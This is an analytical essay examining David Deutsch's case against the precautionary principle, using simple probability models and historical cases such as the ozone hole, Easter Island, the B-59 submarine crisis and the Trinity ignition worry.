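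The third premise makes the argument general. Without it, someone could say that certain dangers will always be beyond human power and can only be avoided. But people who favour caution can use the premise equally well, because it doesn't settle which problems to solve first. If biologists can learn to cure malaria, they can presumably also learn to recall a gene drive, and other people may reasonably ask them to learn that first.

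### Whether the conclusion follows

Even if premises 1 to 4 are all true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises show that the rule weakens people's defences, but whether people end up less safe also depends on how many dangers they face, and a rule against untested things would presumably prevent some of those dangers.

If $n$ grave dangers arise in a century and each has a chance $p$ of overwhelming the people who face it, the expected number of disasters is $np$. In an invented example, $n = 10$ and $p = 1/20$ without the rule, which gives 0.5 expected disasters a century. Under the rule people know less, so $p$ rises to $1/5$. Deutsch's conclusion is then right if the rule cuts the number of dangers to 4, because the expected number of disasters rises to 0.8, but wrong if the rule cuts it to 2, because the expected number falls to 0.4.

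Deutsch has reasons to think that the number of dangers would not fall far, because many of them are natural. By his figure, an asteroid a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in 250,000 years, which is a 0.04% chance per century. But Rees's estimate of the chance that civilization will end this century is more than a thousand times as high. Deutsch can fairly dismiss that estimate as prophecy, but he then has no basis for saying that the dangers the rule would prevent are smaller than those it would leave people unprotected against.

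He has a different way of closing the gap. An innovation that "does not destroy the growth of knowledge", he writes, can do only finite harm, while the good that may come of it has no limit. If that is so, people who keep innovating can absorb their losses and come out ahead in the long run. The restriction he places on the innovation is the argument's missing premise:

6. The errors that people make on the way leave them able to notice and correct those errors.

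This premise makes the argument much stronger, but not conclusive. A potentially unlimited good may not arrive, and those who suffer the finite harm may not be those who benefit. Without the premise, the reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, because the more good continued progress would bring, the more people lose if an error ends it. Rees makes this point when he says that a single catastrophe could end progress for ever.

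Deutsch knows that there is a "rare and deadly sort of error: it prevents itself from being undone", a phrase quoted in *The Beginning of Infinity Optimism* (2017), a reader's notes on his book. The notes apply the phrase to the suppression of criticism and conclude that nobody should destroy the means of detecting and eliminating errors. A weapon that killed the critics would also violate this rule.

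The chapter on optimism does not explain how to tell in advance which innovations might do this. Premise 6 is a conjecture about each innovation, like a piecemeal reformer's belief that a change can be undone, and Deutsch opposes making innovators prove such conjectures before they act. But someone who went ahead as if premise 6 were known to be true, without trying to find out whether it was, would be a blind optimist by Deutsch's own definition.

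### Weak precaution and the strong rule

Deutsch's argument has little force against the weak form of the precautionary principle. The Rio wording recommends only cost-effective measures, so it already excludes a restriction that does more harm through lost knowledge than it prevents. Deutsch has identified a harm that governments should consider when they apply the principle, but he hasn't given them a reason to abandon it.

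Deutsch accepts some precaution of this sort. He agrees with Rees that people should hedge their bets by moving into space, and he thinks that a catastrophe such as a supervolcano eruption deserves almost as much preventive effort as an extinction. He calls prevention and delay useful but "no more than a minor part" of a strategy, because people can prevent only what they foresee.

One of his arguments does apply to the Rio wording. Officials who want to know whether a measure is cost-effective must estimate costs and benefits decades ahead, and these depend on discoveries that nobody can predict. For this reason, Deutsch regards economic forecasts about climate change as almost pure prophecy. In *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an email interview with John Horgan, he ranks cuts in carbon dioxide third among the responses to climate change, behind geoengineering (deliberate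 intervention in the climate) and measures that reduce its effects on people. But the same objection applies to his ranking, because nobody can foresee how well geoengineering will work either.

Defenders of precaution also describe it differently. The University of East Anglia's *Are some risks just too big to take?* stresses that a lack of evidence of harm is not evidence that there is no harm, a point any follower of Popper should grant. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, the philosopher Rupert Read confines precaution to threats whose downside could be indefinitely bad, and argues that this version escapes the usual criticisms. It does escape Deutsch's claim that harms are finite, since Deutsch made an exception for innovations that would destroy the growth of knowledge. Read and Deutsch could both accept a special rule for such cases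 and still disagree about which technologies it covers.

Deutsch's argument therefore applies mainly to the strong rule, applied to everything, that the Wingspread organisers came close to endorsing. The moratorium that IUCN's members rejected was narrower, since it allowed contained research and a later congress could have lifted it. To use Deutsch's argument against the moratorium, someone would have to show that biologists would learn something important from open releases that they could not learn from caged experiments, and that people could still correct the harm from a bad release.

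### Resilience and the proactionary principle

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky reached a similar conclusion without appealing to physics. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) contrasts resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear, with anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent them. Like Deutsch, he linked safety to criticism and democracy. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he compares learning from error to rejecting hypotheses and to voting officials out. But he did not claim that every evil has a remedy, and he preferred prevention where people know what will happen, when, and what to do about it. According to the sociologist James Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, Wildavsky's "rule of sacrifice" makes the stability of the whole depend on risk-taking by its parts, which presupposes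 that a part can fail without bringing down the rest. Short objects that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, often thanks to the kind of government monitoring that Wildavsky distrusted. He also thinks that Wildavsky neglects fairness, since a gain for society as a whole is little comfort to those whom other people's errors may harm.

The philosopher Max More's proactionary principle is a procedure for making decisions about technology. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which grew out of a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation, places the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology, the reverse of the Wingspread statement. It allows restrictions in proportion to the likely harm, gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones, and requires decision-makers to reopen the question later. Deutsch offers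 no comparable procedure, and he would probably distrust the explicit forecasts that More's depends on. More would consider a restriction only if the harm were both severe and significantly probable, so a small chance of ending the growth of knowledge might not qualify. Deutsch's exception for innovations that would end it has no such threshold.

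## Soluble in principle and solved in time

Premise 3 of Deutsch's argument, that people can remove any evil physical law does not impose if they have the right knowledge, doesn't mention dates. It is easy to confuse two claims here:

- For every problem, there is some knowledge that would solve it.
- People will find that knowledge before the problem has done its harm.

A problem is soluble in principle if the laws of physics permit a solution, and it would still be soluble in this sense if everybody had died. The claim that it will be solved in time is a forecast about what particular people will do and how soon. Rabies was a soluble problem in 1880, since Louis Pasteur had a working vaccine by 1885, but the vaccine came too late for people who caught the disease in 1880. Solubility in principle is compatible with every disaster that has ever happened, so anyone who wants to go ahead with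 a dangerous technology on the ground that people will fix whatever goes wrong needs the forecast, or at least some reason to think it likely.

### What Deutsch grants

Deutsch distinguishes between a problem being soluble in principle and being solved in time. In the chapter on optimism, he writes that people fail "because we did not know enough, in time". He calls the evils that people lack the time or resources to remove "parochial". They may look parochial on a cosmic scale, but they can still kill everyone living nearby.

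In a talk in Oxford, Deutsch (2005) applied the same condition to civilization. A supernova a few light years away would kill everyone, he said, and survival depends on "whether we create the relevant knowledge in time". He also thought that people notice some problems too late to avoid them. On the prevailing theory, he said, it was already too late to avoid a climate disaster, and probably had been before anyone knew of the danger. He concluded that people must be good at putting things right, which also takes time.

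Deutsch also does not think progress is guaranteed. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he said that unlimited horizons do not ensure that people will make progress, or that they won't start declining tomorrow. Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a mostly favorable essay, interprets him the same way.

Solving a problem in time may also require persuading people to use the solution, which could take longer than discovering it. In another interview, Walker's *Against Bayesianism*, Deutsch imagines a forecaster in 1900 who learns by magic that nuclear energy is coming. The forecaster might conclude that carbon dioxide will never build up in the atmosphere, because people will stop needing fossil fuels. But nobody in 1900 could have known that an environmental movement would turn people against nuclear power.

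### The prisoner's year

Deutsch's story of the prisoner who promises to teach the king's horse to talk also has a deadline, since the reprieve lasts only a year. Deutsch says the prisoner might instead persuade the king to repeal the law he broke, learn a conjuring trick that makes the horse seem to talk, escape, or think of another task that would please the king more. According to Deutsch, the list of possibilities is infinite, and only one has to succeed, even if each is unlikely.

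Small chances add up, so ten independent ideas with a 5% chance each give the prisoner about a 40% chance that at least one works. But even an infinite list of ideas doesn't guarantee that one will work. If the first has a 1/4 chance of working within the year, the second 1/8, the third 1/16 and so on, his total chance can never exceed 1/2. Deutsch would object to assigning these probabilities, though he made a judgment of likelihood himself when he called each possibility unlikely.

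The year's delay is more important than the list of possible escapes, because every escape that Deutsch imagines depends on it. The prisoner begins by getting the execution postponed, and he needs no new knowledge about horses to do that. Deutsch elsewhere treats delay as a minor part of any strategy against disaster, but in this story it gives creativity a chance to work. A conjuring trick that the prisoner mastered a month after the deadline would be useless.

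### A race between solution and disaster

A simple model shows what determines whether a solution comes in time. Suppose that a single danger threatens a group of people. Disaster strikes at a rate of $h$ per year and a solution arrives at a rate of $s$ per year, so the average waits are $1/h$ and $1/s$ years. The chance that the solution comes first is

$$P = \int_0^\infty s e^{-st}\, e^{-ht}\, dt = \frac{s}{s+h}.$$

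Inside the integral, $s e^{-st}\,dt$ is the chance that the solution arrives at about time $t$, and $e^{-ht}$ is the chance that disaster has not struck by then. If a solution takes 10 years on average and disaster takes 30, then $s = 1/10$, $h = 1/30$ and the chance that the solution arrives in time is 0.75.

Halving $h$ raises the chance to 0.86, and so does doubling $s$. Doubling both leaves it at 0.75, because only the ratio of the two rates matters. So in the model, faster progress helps only if it speeds up remedies more than dangers. It clearly does so for natural dangers, since better telescopes don't make an asteroid arrive sooner. But a technology for removing a danger can also create one. The astronomer Carl Sagan opposed developing ways to deflect asteroids, because someone could use them to steer one towards the Earth. Deutsch told Walker that Sagan's opposition was a mistake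 and that people should develop the technology faster. In the model's terms, he is assuming that faster development would add much more to $s$ than to $h$.

Precautionary restraint usually delays the danger but also slows the search for solutions. It improves the chance of being in time when it reduces $h$ by a larger proportion than $s$. If a restriction halves $h$ and cuts $s$ by a third, that chance rises from 0.75 to 0.80. If it halves $h$ but cuts $s$ by two thirds, the chance falls to 0.67.

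The model makes strong assumptions. It treats both rates as constant, although researchers build on earlier results and usually work harder once they are frightened. It treats the two arrival times as independent, although a near miss may prompt work that prevents a later disaster. It assumes that the solution works completely and at once, and that the disaster is a single event, whereas many harms build up gradually. It also assumes that people start looking for a solution as soon as the danger exists.

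To relax that last assumption, suppose people do not notice the danger for $D$ years. They must first survive those years, so the chance becomes $e^{-hD}\,s/(s+h)$. The table compares an immediate start with a delay of 10 years.

| Rates | Search starts at once | Search starts after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| $s$ doubled | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| $h$ halved | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Both doubled | 0.75 | 0.39 |

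If people take time to notice a danger, slowing the danger helps more than speeding up the search for a solution, because it also protects them before they notice it. Speeding up both then makes matters worse, unless people also get quicker at noticing the danger.

### The ozone layer and Easter Island

Manufacturers began using chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators around 1930 and later put them in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet measured any loss. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring, which no one had predicted. Governments agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal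 Protocol of 1987, thirteen years after the warning, and later agreed to phase them out. The ozone layer is now recovering, though scientists do not expect the ozone over Antarctica to return to its 1980 level until about the 2060s.

Deutsch can fairly claim this as a success for knowledge, because chemists worked out the danger from theory and manufacturers found substitutes. It was also a success for restraint, because the remedy was to stop making the gases and some governments began to act before anyone had observed the harm. Manufacturers disputed the case against CFCs for more than a decade, although Deutsch said in his Oxford talk that "there isn't going to be much argument" when people know how to avoid a disaster for less than the disaster would cost.

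The thirteen years also leave out most of the race, which began around 1930, more than forty years before anyone noticed the danger. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, argued in his Nobel lecture that people had been lucky. If industry had used bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones, he said, there would have been a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons by the 1970s. The problem would have been just as soluble in principle, but Crutzen thought chemists would probably not yet have known enough to identify the cause.

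Easter Island used to be the standard example of a society that ran out of time. In Diamond's *Easter's End*, the islanders wipe out their forest and their society descends into chaos and cannibalism. The broadcaster David Attenborough told a similar story as a warning to the whole planet. In his chapter on sustainability, Deutsch blames the collapse on the islanders' failure to find new solutions. He thinks they could have avoided it if they had known more and put less effort into statues.

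Many archaeologists now doubt that this collapse happened. The Dish's *The Mystery Of Easter Island* (2012) describes a rival view of the islanders, the Rapanui, as a resilient and ingenious people who could walk giant statues upright across miles of rough ground. NOVA's *Easter Island Origins* says the statues were made from 1300 to some time after the 1700s, which does not fit well with a civilization that had already fallen when Europeans arrived in 1722. In 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues, who sequenced the genomes of 15 islanders, found no sign of a population crash in the 1600s. They found that the population had grown until the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru carried off much of it. The few captives who returned brought smallpox.

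If this newer account is right, the island is poor evidence for both Diamond and Deutsch. The islanders lost their trees but kept feeding themselves, so a society that Deutsch regards as static apparently coped in time. The disaster that overwhelmed them came from outside with almost no warning. Islanders died of smallpox decades after doctors in Europe began vaccinating people against it in the 1790s. Deutsch could rightly say that they lacked knowledge, but this doesn't show that a more inventive society on the island would have discovered vaccination by 1863.

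### Whether a discovery can have a probability

Deutsch would reject the race model because it needs a rate at which solutions arrive, and he thinks that nobody can give a probability to an outcome that depends on future discoveries. He used the same reasoning against Rees, and by it he also rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. Ord has fairly firm evidence about natural dangers. The University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette* explains that people have survived asteroids and volcanoes for 200,000 years, so these are unlikely to wipe them out in any one century. There is no such record of surviving new technologies. When Walker asked whether estimates like Ord's should help set priorities, Deutsch said "absolutely not". He made an exception for probabilities that follow from a good explanation,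 such as the chance of a collision with an object from the asteroid belt.

Deutsch developed the objection in Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, a conversation with the psychologist Steven Pinker. Walker asked them about "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Most people who use the term are Bayesians, who express their beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence comes in. Deutsch said that a Bayesian cannot answer zero or one, because then no evidence could change the answer. But he said that anyone who gives another number, even one in a million, has already lost the argument, because the other person will say that the end of civilization is infinitely bad and therefore justifies any sacrifice to prevent it. By then, in his view, they are only discussing what is in somebody's head, which has nothing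 to do with "the real probability, which is unknowable". He would rather they discussed what would happen if someone built a particular kind of computer.

This is a good argument against treating a loss as infinite, but not against taking small probabilities into account. If extinction would kill ten billion people, a one-in-a-million chance of it amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, which is a reason to spend something on prevention, but not everything. Deutsch's wording is also puzzling, because calling a probability unknowable implies that there is one, whereas in Oxford he had said that probability was the wrong category.

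Pinker agreed that people who are spectacularly ignorant may be picking numbers at random. But he pointed out that people bet on single events, and that the prices respond sensibly to news. He had been following a market on whether the president of Harvard would have to resign by the end of the year. He also cited Philip Tetlock, who found that forecasters who give numbers and adjust them regularly do better than pundits with big ideas. Deutsch replied that people profit in such markets by knowing something that others don't, as he did when he bought Apple shares while everyone expected the company to fail. Neither man's examples settle the matter, because Tetlock's forecasters could find out fairly soon whether they had been right, while nobody has a track record of forecasting the end of civilization or the discoveries that might prevent it.

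### The case against longtermism

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host a podcast together, argue against probability estimates of this kind in Shapira's *Is P(Doom) Meaningful*. They have also used Popper's ideas to argue against longtermism, which in its strong form is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future matter most. In *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion*, Masrani relies on Popper's distinction between laws and trends. Astronomers can say that Halley's Comet will return in 2061 because gravity is a law, but forecasts about humanity rest on trends, and trends stop. Max Daniel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had objected that forecasts about AI differ from forecasts about the climate only in degree. Masrani answers that the greenhouse effect follows from the laws of physics, while the steady doubling of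 transistors on a chip is only a trend.

The distinction is less clear than Masrani suggests. The temperature in 2100 depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit, so it depends on inventions and politics as well as physics. Masrani himself says in an appendix that climate predictions eighty or a hundred years ahead are basically meaningless when detailed information is lacking. People can also know that a trend could stop without knowing whether it will stop before it does any harm.

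In *Strong Longtermism, Irrefutability, and Moral Progress*, Chugg objects that no evidence could ever refute the longtermists' numbers. One example comes from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who assume that a quadrillion people are still to come. If $1 billion in grants reduced the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.001%, a donation of $10,000 would do as much good as saving 100,000 lives. If the reduction were a hundred times smaller, the figure would still be 1,000 lives. The same donation would save about three people from malaria, at the $3,500 a life quoted in Masrani's *A response to the EA forum*. Masrani calls it an error to equate made-up probabilities with measured ones in this way. Chugg adds that people improve their moral ideas by seeing the results of acting on them, and that a policy aimed a thousand years ahead gives them no results to learn from.

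These are strong objections to multiplying a guess by an enormous population. They matter less in disputes about precaution, where the harm might come within decades and the people at risk may already be alive. A campaigner who fears a gene drive, for example, can make the case for precaution without appealing to a vast future population.

### Confidence without numbers

A reader called Linch replied to Chugg that people who refuse to give numbers still act on their intuitions, as if these were good enough to produce accurate decisions. Linch wrote that it is easy to lie with numbers but even easier to lie without them. Chugg answered that people who admit their ignorance stop looking for the best possible choice, accept that any choice will have unintended bad consequences, and concentrate on being good at correcting them.

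That answer depends on the corrections coming in time. If nobody can say how likely a timely solution is, an optimist who relies on one has no better support than a pessimist who expects none.

Some critics think both sides can use probabilities after all. A commenter on *David Deutsch on How To Think About The Future* points out that a person can give some probability to a "technological solution that does away with problem X" without knowing what the solution will be. Masrani argued in another essay, *A Case Against Strong Longtermism*, that probabilities over all possible futures make no mathematical sense because there are infinitely many such futures. One reader objected that by this reasoning nobody could estimate how many guests will come to a Christmas party, since a party also has infinitely many possible futures. A follower of Deutsch can reply that the number of guests does not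 depend on ideas nobody has had yet. But the follower then cannot say whether remedies that do depend on such ideas are likely to arrive.

By his own rules, Deutsch may claim that a problem is soluble, but not that people will solve it by a certain date. He accepted this when Walker asked him about a passage in *The Beginning of Infinity* that seems to say people will achieve immortality within the next few lifetimes. Deutsch said that if he had written that people would solve the problem within a given number of years, it was a prophecy and he should not have put it that way. He could say only that nothing known in biology sets a fixed limit to life.

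He does appeal to experience. He told Patel that people have been getting safer throughout the history of civilization, and that an asteroid ten kilometres across, which would once have ended humanity, would now just mean higher taxes. He also says that no civilization has died of too much scientific knowledge, while many died because they lacked a little more knowledge about hygiene or irrigation. This record is some reason for confidence, but it is a trend, so Masrani's warning about trends applies to it too.

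People can still choose what to find out first, even if they have no probabilities. Patel asked Deutsch about gain-of-function research, in which biologists alter pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous. Deutsch would not stop research just because it might lead to new knowledge, but he said it might be reasonable to learn how to make laboratories more secure first. He called this choice of order a problem of "scheduling". He agreed that halting the work until laboratories met a certain standard would be reasonable in principle, though he suspected that the halt would be unnecessary and the standard inappropriate. In the race model, finding the safeguard first raises $s$ before the risky work raises $h$. That improves the odds against a laboratory accident whatever the two rates are, but if the postponed research would have helped to cure natural diseases, people would remain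 exposed to them for longer.

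## Errors that disable the means of correction

Deutsch's argument against precaution depends on premise 6, that the errors people make along the way leave them able to notice and correct those errors. An error that killed everyone would make the premise false, but an error can also become impossible to correct while most people are still alive.

### Where correction can break down

To correct an error, people have to notice it, find its cause, devise a remedy and apply it, and enough of them have to survive to do so. An error can prevent any of these things.

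People may not notice an error in time to correct it. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom imagines an engineered virus that combines a high death rate with a long delay between infection and illness. If such a virus escaped from a laboratory, carriers would feel well while they spread it, and the first deaths might come only after it had reached most of the world.

An error can also destroy the evidence of its cause. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes how a Soviet submarine, B-59, nearly started a nuclear war on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. An American warship was dropping small depth charges as warning shots to make the submarine surface. B-59 had no radio contact, its ventilator had broken, crew members were passing out, and nobody aboard knew whether war had already begun. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare a torpedo about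 as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and the political officer consented. On any other submarine in the group, their agreement would have been enough to launch it, but the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, happened to be on board and refused. If Savitsky had fired, the people who knew why would probably have died, and survivors of the war that followed could hardly have traced it to a misunderstood warning.

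Sometimes people know the cause of a problem but have no remedy. Bostrom reports that Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally made a strain of mousepox that killed every unprotected mouse. It also killed half of the vaccinated mice, defeating much of the existing protection.

People may also have a remedy and be unable to apply it. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) recalls the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the rubber seals on the booster rockets, had warned of a catastrophe six months earlier. The day before the launch, they concluded that it was too cold to launch safely. Their managers agreed at first but overruled them after NASA officials objected. The engineers had found the fault and its cause, and the remedy was to wait. The accident killed the seven astronauts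 but did not disable NASA, so a commission could investigate it. In an appendix to the commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman noted that managers aimed for one catastrophe in 100,000 launches, while engineers estimated the risk at about one in 100.

A government could make this last kind of failure permanent. In the interview *Mankind is underestimating risk* (2012), Bostrom said that new technology might make it so easy to watch a population and weed out dissidents that a worldwide tyranny, unlike earlier tyrannies, would never fall. Its subjects might know exactly what was wrong and how to fix it, but be unable to act. Ord therefore counts a failed world "with no way back" as a catastrophe of the same kind as extinction. Popper's refusal to let voters abolish elections protects against this error in one country, where outsiders might still help to undo it, but a world government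 would leave no outsiders to help.

### No second attempt

Bostrom calls a risk existential if it threatens to wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He argues that people cannot manage such risks by trial and error. They learned to cope with epidemics, droughts and industrial accidents because these happened many times and there were always survivors who could learn from them. No existential disaster has happened yet, so people have not developed habits for dealing with one, and after the first it would be too late. Bostrom concludes that people must anticipate new threats and act decisively against them, even if this requires moral and economic sacrifices. Ord agrees that these risks need "foresight rather than trial and error".

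A follower of Deutsch will ask where the foresight would come from, since nobody can predict inventions that nobody has thought of. Bostrom partly concedes this by including "something unforeseen" in his list of possible disasters, because he thinks it would be foolish to assume that people have already imagined every serious risk. But someone about to do a particular thing can ask what existing theories imply about it, and Deutsch would count a well-explained answer as a prediction rather than a prophecy. Bostrom's argument therefore shows more convincingly that people should examine a dangerous proposal before trying it than that they can plan for a century of unknown dangers.

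### The arithmetic of ruin

A risk that seems small when taken once may not be small if people keep taking it. Taleb, Read and colleagues base their case for precaution on this in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). They define ruin as an irrecoverable loss, like that of a gambler with no money left to bet. Mathematicians call such a state an absorbing barrier, because a process that reaches it stops there.

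If each trial independently carries a chance $p$ of ruin, the chance of surviving $n$ trials is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

With a 1% chance of ruin per trial, the chance of surviving 100 trials is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Taleb and colleagues use a risk of one in 10,000, which also gives about 37% after 10,000 trials. The chance of survival approaches zero with more trials, even though each one looks just as reasonable as the one before. Ord makes a similar point about the present age in *The Precipice*, which a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sums up as saying that humanity cannot carry on playing Russian roulette.

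A high average gain can hide a high chance of ruin. Suppose each trial has a 1% chance of ruining a society and otherwise makes it 5% richer. After 100 trials, its average wealth is about 48 times the original, but that average combines a 37% chance of being about 130 times as rich with a 63% chance of having nothing. Deutsch's hope that unlimited gains will outweigh finite losses is open to the same objection if even a few of those losses are ruinous.

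Taleb and colleagues also draw the opposite conclusion from Deutsch about fallibility. They argue that the less people trust their models, the more probability they should give to extreme outcomes, including ruin, so doubt about a model is a reason for more caution when ruin is possible. They add that evidence of ruin always comes too late to be useful, and they would require anyone whose action might cause ruin to show with scientific near-certainty that it won't. They limit this rule to harm that could spread through a whole system, so it doesn't cover small amounts of nuclear energy, where the damage from an accident would be local.

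The arithmetic is correct, but it applies only if each trial carries an independent risk. Often people are unsure about a single fact that all the trials share. Suppose there is a 1% chance that some reaction is possible, and that the first test would set it off if it were. People who survive the first test learn that the reaction doesn't happen under those conditions, so repeating the test adds no danger. The chance of surviving 100 such tests is 99%, whereas it would be 37% if each test carried an independent 1% risk. International crises are more like independent risks, because each one involves new captains and new misunderstandings. Even then, the chance of surviving for ever need not fall to zero if the risk per trial falls quickly enough.

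Taleb and colleagues go further and treat ruin as infinitely harmful, so any chance of it, however tiny, outweighs every possible benefit. But refusing a technology may also carry a tiny chance of ruin, for example from a plague that the technology would have stopped. The expected harm would then be infinite either way, and comparing the two wouldn't show which choice is better.

They also apply their rule to all genetically modified crops, because modified plants can spread and interbreed with wild ones in ways that nobody can reverse. That might be a good reason for care, but permanent damage to an ecosystem would not usually stop people from learning. The ruin argument therefore needs a further reason to think the harm would disable correction.

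### Deutsch's imperative

*The Beginning of Infinity* contains a dialogue between Socrates and the god Hermes that links morality to the theory of knowledge, according to the podcast episode *Do Not Destroy The Means of Error Correction*. In the dialogue, as quoted on the site Quotewise, Deutsch asks whether "the moral imperative not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes" is the only one and all other moral truths follow from it. Since he only asks this, it would be unfair to treat it as his settled doctrine, but the idea allows someone to argue for precaution from within his own view.

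People can destroy the means of correction by mistake as well as on purpose, because their belief that a step will leave those means intact is a guess. In an essay in *Possible Minds*, Deutsch (2019) wrote that any ability based on guessing needs a way to correct the guesses, because "most guesses will be wrong at first". If the guess that a step is safe is wrong, nobody will be able to correct it afterwards. People who accept the imperative therefore have to test that guess before they act on it.

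The imperative against destroying the means of correction should also cover risking them, just as a rule against killing people should cover reckless driving. A critic could object that the imperative forbids only destruction, but Price quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that we hold people responsible for considering what will happen if they are wrong, and expect more care when the consequences are serious.

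The imperative also cannot forbid every conceivable risk. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) considers the worry that dropping a pencil might somehow end the world. It argues that because nobody can describe a plausible way for that to happen, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. An engineered virus is different because biologists can explain how it might do the damage.

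The imperative therefore seems to require precaution when an action could plausibly disable correction. This means seriously trying to refute the claim that correction would survive, and being willing to hold back while that claim is in doubt. It doesn't require proof of safety, which no fallibilist could supply. Price draws a comparison with criminal courts, where the burden of proof falls mainly on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is such a grave harm. By the same reasoning, he thinks people who want to dismiss a warning of catastrophe need a much stronger case than those who want others to take it seriously.

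Deutsch could reply that restraint may also damage the means of correction, as he believes it did in static societies. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the imperative always favours waiting. But people still have to examine the dangerous action, because the imperative applies to both action and restraint.

### Survivors and near misses

One reply to the case for precaution is that hardly any error would kill everyone. Deutsch told Patel that people could not currently end civilization even if they tried. Unleashing every weapon they had would cause vast suffering, he said, but some people would survive and "resolve never to do that again". In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the sociologist Steve Fuller similarly objects that Bostrom concentrates on total annihilation, when the loss of a large part of humanity is much more likely.

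They may be right about how many people would survive, although Bostrom notes that the effects of a large nuclear war on the climate are not well known. But to correct the error, the survivors would also have to work out what had happened and build institutions that prevented a repetition, probably without most of the universities, records and governments they would need. Resolving to prevent another war would not be enough. Many survivors of the First World War resolved never to have another, and the second began 21 years after the first ended. Ord told Axios in *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) that humanity "mostly learns through trial and error", but that this only really works while people can still feel the sting.

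Deutsch's own imperative is also a reason not to take much comfort in survivors. In a comment on *Book Review*, a LessWrong post about Deutsch's book, a reader argues that Deutsch does not consider deaths acceptable so long as somebody is left to create knowledge. On this reading, the imperative protects the ability to create knowledge in individuals, institutions and nations, so a war that left a few scattered villages would have violated it millions of times.

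Near misses are a better source of lessons because people can learn from them with almost no harm done. The crisis aboard B-59 could have taught both navies to agree on signals and to keep nuclear weapons away from captains who might lose contact. But Ord writes that the episode came to light only recently, so for decades most of the people who needed the lesson didn't have it. Some dangers may also come without such a warning. A reaction that spreads through the whole atmosphere, unlike a fire that starts small, might not have a harmless early version.

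### Criticism before the trial

The most Popperian reply is that people can reject a bad plan by criticising it, without trying it. The first atomic bomb test is good evidence for this. During the Second World War the physicist Edward Teller worried that a fission explosion might get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air, and that the reaction might spread around the planet. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reports that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, called this the "ultimate catastrophe". Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* says Teller took his concerns to other physicists, including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division and was an authority on fusion. Bethe later said in an interview, quoted in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, that he had not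 believed it "from the first minute". He found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller then worked through the problem. For a reaction to spread, fusion in each newly heated region of air has to release more energy than the region loses. Hot electrons radiate energy very quickly, and the physicists found that these losses exceeded the gains at every temperature they considered. Where they were unsure of the physics, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Konopinski had ruled out ignition before the Trinity test of July 1945, according to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), though Enrico Fermi still jokingly took bets on whether the test would destroy the world.

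Bethe (1946) published a separate argument the following year. He wrote that an exploding bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees, whereas the centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million. Even at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions would fall short of sustaining themselves by a factor of at least $10^{26}$. He also pointed out that stars contain all the elements common in air and water. If those elements could burn explosively at such temperatures, they would already have done so in the stars. The comparison with stars was a valuable check because it did not require physicists to have thought of every possible reaction.

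The physicists thus refuted a frightening theory without endangering anyone, and as far as ignition was concerned, they had good grounds for going ahead. But their criticism was less open than Popper would have wished. They wrote their full report only in 1946, after bombs had exploded over two cities, and it stayed secret until 1973. Before the test, nearly all the critics were people working to build the bomb. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent notes that the report recommended further work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Kent also doubts that the risk of three in a million that people later quoted could have come from any meaningful calculation. A risk of that size would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths in a world of some 2.3 billion people.

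In a later case, criticism failed to catch an error in advance. In the Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, but its designers had predicted 6 to 7, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, though other accounts give predictions from 4 to 8. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that 40% of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6, which the designers expected to feed the explosion. They had assumed that the rest, lithium-7, would contribute almost nothing, but it supplied much of the extra energy. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

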